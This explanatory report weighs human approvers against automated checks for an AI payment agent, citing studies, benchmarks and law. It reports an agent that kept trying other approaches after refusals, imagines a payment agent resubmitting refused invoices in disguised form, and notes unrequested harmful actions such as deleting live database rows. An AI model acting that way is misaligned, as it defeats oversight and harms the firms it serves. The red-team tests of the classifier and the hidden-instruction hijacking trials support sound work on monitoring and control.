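| New supplier or changed bank account | 24 | Employee phones the supplier | 10 | 240 |
| Yearly review of limits for the 2,000 largest suppliers | 8 | Finance manager | 5 | 40 |
| First payment to a new or changed account | 24 | Approver | 3 | 72 |
| Other payment above $50,000 | 60 | Approver | 3 | 180 |
| Other payment outside its mandate or with a record missing | 56 | Approver | 3 | 168 |
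| Random sample of the remaining payments | 40 | Approver | 5 | 200 |
| Planted test | 4 | Approver | 3 | 12 |
| All other payments | 3,820 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The agent prepares the payments but can't change a bank account, a mandate or a routing rule. Smaller suppliers share a low default limit. A payment within its limit goes out without a person's approval if the invoice matches the order and delivery and an employee has confirmed the account.

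Three approvers share the 184 requests. Each reviews about 61 in two sessions of about 30, well below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers caught so little. For each request, the screen shows the account's history and a one-sentence description of the payment's consequences. For payments above $50,000, the manager who ordered the goods records what arrived before seeing the agent's figures.

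Refusing a payment freezes all payments to that supplier until a person lifts the freeze. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who described a coding agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. A payment agent could similarly resubmit a refused invoice in a different form.

The whole process takes about 15 hours of staff time a day, while looking at every payment for 33.2 seconds would take about 37 hours. At $100 an hour, the process costs about $380,000 a year. It would cover that cost by preventing roughly three frauds a year of $123,000 each, the average loss in the FBI's business email compromise complaints.

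The planted tests show whether approvers are paying attention. Four tests a day add up to about 250 a quarter. If approvers catch 70% of them, the true rate is probably within about six percentage points of that. The firm should report the catch rate separately for each type of test, alongside the share of genuine requests that approvers refuse. If approvers catch duplicates but miss changed accounts, they may need better information about accounts more than a reminder to concentrate. A few fake emails a month asking to change a supplier's bank account would test whether employees call to confirm the change.

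The random sample checks the routing rules, but it can't rule out rare fraud. Sampling forty payments a day covers 10,000 a year. Even if the approver found no bad payments among them, the true rate of bad payments could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 290 of the 965,000 payments that the rules class as routine each year. That assumes the approver would recognize every bad payment in the sample. The sample should find common errors, such as wrong prices, but may well miss a hijacked account.

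A firm has to learn about rare frauds from the ones it discovers too late. When a supplier complains that a bill is overdue, the firm should find out whether the phone call failed, an approver released the payment, or the routing rules never sent it to a person. If no person reviewed the payment, retraining the approvers would not prevent the next fraud.

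## Should automated checks replace the human approver?

In the design for 4,000 payments a day, three approvers review 180 payments and four planted tests, and software releases the other 3,820 payments without anyone reading them. A firm could let software decide on the 180 too. The argument for this is that people catch few bad requests, tire quickly and cost much more than software. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers supports this argument, but it was about coding commands, while a smaller comparison used actual invoices.

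### People and language models check the same invoices

Companies that hire law firms usually set billing rules, and someone has to check each invoice against them. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested people and six language models on this job, using 50 invoices with 492 lines in total. Some of the bills were anonymized client bills and others were realistic invented ones. The rules covered things like late submission, expense caps and unrelated tasks lumped into one entry.

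Nine experienced reviewers first decided which lines and invoices a client should dispute, and their consensus served as the correct answer. Lawyers and legal billing staff then each reviewed a random selection of the invoices.

| Reviewer | Score for approving or disputing the invoice | Score for finding bad lines | Average time per invoice | Average cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 82–92% | 52–81% | 4–21 seconds | $0.13 or less |
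| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 43% | 195 seconds | $4.27 |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 40% | 258 seconds | $4.47 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 37% | 317 seconds | $4.17 |

The score for bad lines combines the share of bad lines a reviewer found with the share of flagged lines that were bad, so it is not a catch rate. The weakest model did better than the strongest group of people on both scores. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

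The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, and their test favoured the models in some ways. The team refined each model's instructions through repeated testing, while the people got one attempt and could not revise their answers. The people also saw only the invoice and the rules, whereas at work they would know something about the legal case and the history with the law firm. Whitehouse and colleagues think missing this context probably lowered the people's scores.

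Reviewers also stated whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, taking business relationships and other practical matters into account. Their average agreement with the experts rose from 72% to 78% when they used this discretion. Agreement rose for six of the 11 reviewers, none of them an experienced lawyer, and fell for three experienced lawyers. Each person reviewed only about 20 invoices, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

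The test is good evidence for letting software check invoices against written rules. It has little bearing on the hijacked carton supplier, because nobody in the test had to work out whether an invoice was genuine or who owned the bank account.

### What happened in real coding sessions

Anthropic also looked at how its classifier performed in ordinary use. It took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated checks.

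Users chose how to run their sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and those who chose automated checks may have been doing different work. The way sessions were flagged could also distort the comparison. Suppose each method had 10,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6% for manual approval and 2.4% for automated checks, even though the two methods were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions behind its percentages.

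Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by spending two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in everyday use.

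Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a destination for code was public or private. A payment checker would probably benefit similarly from knowing when a supplier's bank account last changed.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent into leaking data or committing financial fraud. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with automated checks. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the checks, so most of the protection came from the models rather than the checks.

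The software industry has adopted automated checks without waiting for better evidence. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started with automated checks, although a configuration for health data still started with manual approval.

### Frauds that software misses

Automated checks on payments have done much worse than Anthropic's classifier did on commands. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) of Gordon AI tested detectors on 20 kinds of fraud against agents that buy data and services online. They generated artificial payments using prices and failure rates from real ones, and tuned the detectors on honest payments alone to flag no more than 10% of honest sessions. The table shows some of the results.

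| What happened | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The buyer's claimed identity did not match the authenticated one | 100% |
| The seller made the agent retry and pay again | 100% |
| The payment was over the agent's limit | 90% |
| The money went to a substituted payee | 6% |
| A genuine seller charged 15% to 70% too much | 3% |
| Nothing was wrong | 6.5% |

For 8 of the 20 kinds of fraud, the detectors flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than honest ones. Most kinds had only 25 to 40 examples, so a result could be off by about 19 percentage points. It is still clear that, overall, software caught what it could establish by comparing two records, such as a duplicate payment.

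Overcharging was hard to detect because legitimate prices also changed. Nearly 15% of legitimate purchases cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, so the detectors allowed increases of up to 45%. Catching more of the overcharging would have required refusing about a fifth of legitimate payments. A person with the same data would face the same problem. The problem should be less serious for the carton invoice, because the purchase order fixes the price in advance.

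The substituted payee is more like Monday's change of bank account. Automated checks that use only the payment data are unlikely to solve that problem, and a firm that relied on them would still need call-back verification.

The benchmark also includes an argument against human review of very small payments. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times the median real payment of $0.007. Running their detectors on the test payments would cost $138, including $123 for human review, to protect payments worth $18. Even at 10 cents a review, the total cost would exceed the value of the payments.

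This argument does not apply to supplier invoices. The real payments came from six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them. The researchers calculate that the detectors break even at a median payment of about $0.05, and that human review becomes affordable once agents spend whole dollars at a time. For tiny payments, they suggest that a person examine the agent itself once enough suspicious evidence has accumulated.

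### When the checker makes the same mistake

A firm might use a language model to check the payment agent's work. If both models read the same altered vendor record, both will probably accept the bank account as correct. The checker can also receive too little evidence. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a model given only the agent's stated reasoning, without the actual payment, caught 5% of the cases in which the two contradicted each other.

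Models can also make the same mistakes when the evidence is good. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when both models were accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Training on much of the same text is a plausible cause, but neither paper establishes it.

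Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, the errors of judges from different companies were about as similar as those of judges from the same company. This conflicts with the earlier finding that the developer matters, perhaps because the tasks differed or because models have since become more alike.

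Even a different type of software can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one decision model, even at higher effort settings.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models judged agents' conversations in airline and retail tasks, and their errors leaned in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI also makes, was harsher on GPT-4o. The judges split two against two on 27% of conversations, and the combined result depended on how the researchers treated these ties. A firm that combined several checkers would have to decide whether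 to hold or release a payment when they tie.

None of these papers tested payments, but the formula for the share of bad payments that two approvers both miss shows how much correlated errors could matter. Suppose a payment agent and the model checking it would each misread 2% of 100,000 invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 40 of the agent's 2,000 errors get past the checker, compared with about 1,020 if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5.

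Conventional code can compare an account number with the one an employee confirmed by phone. This check is useful because it does not share a language model's misreadings, but it can't handle cases its programmers did not foresee.

### What a person adds besides catching errors

A person adds very little to a good classifier's catch rate. In Anthropic's experiment, blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier refused it would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The case for keeping a human approver therefore has to depend mainly on other benefits.

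A human approver can ask about things that aren't in the record. At Medidata, an employee wrote to the real president, and at Pathé, the head office asked what the withdrawals were for. Neither needed to be especially good at comparing documents. Software can send a question too, but only if somebody has decided in advance whom it should ask and when.

Another reason to keep a human approver is that a person can stop the process. An automated check that refuses one fraudulent invoice may go on to approve the next nine from the same hijacked supplier. An employee who discovers the hijacking can freeze the supplier's account, warn the bank and work out which earlier payments were affected. Anthropic's system relies on people in this way, and goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

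A human approver can also answer for the payment. The firm can ask the approver to explain the decision, and knowing this may make the approver more careful. Software has no job or reputation to lose, although the people who chose and configured it do.

These are good reasons to have a responsible person with the power to investigate and intervene, but much weaker reasons to have that person click Approve 4,000 times a day. A finance manager who sets the spending mandates, reads the exceptions and can halt all payments could do everything described here without approving routine invoices one at a time.

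### What the approval does in law

An approval can also determine who bears a loss. In the US, state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern business payment orders and all wire transfers. According to Goodwin, if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

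Suppose the procedure requires two employees to log in and approve each wire. The bank has to check that both approvals arrived in the agreed way, but not whether either employee read the invoice, so a rubber-stamp approval protects the bank about as well as a careful one. Goodwin adds that a user who gives credentials to another person or an AI agent is responsible for what follows unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that the user had withdrawn permission. A firm that lets its agent use an approver's login would therefore probably struggle to recover the money from its bank.

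The law is less settled when a user claims that an agent went beyond its instructions and blames the agent's provider. No statute deals with this directly, and the outcome depends on what the user asked for and what the records show. Goodwin advises providers to keep evidence of what the user reviewed, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a ticked box is not enough.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 also requires public companies in the US to keep internal accounting controls that, among other things, give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorization. A spending mandate that management has approved could probably count as general authorization. If so, this law does not require a person to approve each payment, though the company would still need to show that its controls worked.

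Verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective, according to *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), staff guidance from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies. Under the guidance, auditors should find out what steps the reviewer took, what differences the reviewer investigated and what the reviewer concluded. If the reviewer relied on a computer-generated report, auditors also need evidence that the report was complete and accurate.

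The non-binding guidance covers managers' reviews of financial results, such as comparing a month's expenses with the forecast, but its reasoning applies equally well to payments. An approver can commit a firm to a $17,480 transfer with a click and still give the auditor almost no reason to believe that anyone checked it. The PCAOB also warns auditors not to assume that a control works just because they found no errors. A finance department could easily make the same mistake after a year without a known fraud.

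### Who takes the blame

One weakness of making someone answer for each payment is that the person may have had little power to prevent the loss. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who work beside automated systems often take the blame for failures they barely controlled. Elish compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the human operator protects the reputation of the technology.

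One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing its cooling water. They had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A maintenance problem had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper headline blamed it primarily on human error.

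Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them alone draws attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the operators could see and do. Friday's finance officer would be in a similar position, because the screen left out the bank change and someone else had decided to let the agent edit vendor records. Dismissing the officer would fix neither problem.

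Elish's argument fits some payment frauds better than others. Pathé's executives had far more control than the finance officer, because they saw that the requests were strange, wrote to each other about it and could have phoned Paris. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and the news coverage of them, so it doesn't show how often firms blame approvers unfairly.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can themselves cause harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents about algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies expect. The requirement can nevertheless make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and it lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the employee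 who makes the final decision. A company selling an unreliable payment agent could similarly reassure customers that a person approves every payment.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms. A firm might similarly require its finance department, before a payment agent goes live, to show the board how many planted false invoices its approvers catch. Firms can assess oversight more easily than courts or welfare offices can, because people can usually establish later whether a payment was bad but may never agree on whether a criminal sentence was fair.

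### What the EU AI Act requires

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a badly designed review step should be improved rather than removed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take roughly this view of the EU's main law on AI. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The Act is apparently the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

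The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which the European Commission has estimated at 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, for example in education, asylum or criminal proceedings, not on how strongly its design encourages automation bias. Paying suppliers does not appear to be one of the listed uses, so an ordinary payment agent is probably not covered.

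Article 14 also refers to awareness of the bias, not to reducing it. A provider might conclude that an on-screen warning is enough, although warnings did little to help people notice attacks in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Laux and Ruschemeier argue instead that because the Act requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. It is not yet clear whether courts will agree.

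Providers design the screen, but the firm that uses the system decides how many requests each person handles, which affects how tired that person gets. The Act requires the firm to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this provision doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that firms must address the bias as far as they can control its causes.

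If the law imposes stronger duties but punishes only excessive trust in software, providers may design systems that encourage people to refuse too often. In a finance department, that would mean more late payments to honest suppliers.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A single bad approval rarely proves automation bias, because the approver may have been deceived or careless. Proving it usually requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of decisions. Releasing 300 payments two seconds apart would be one such sign.
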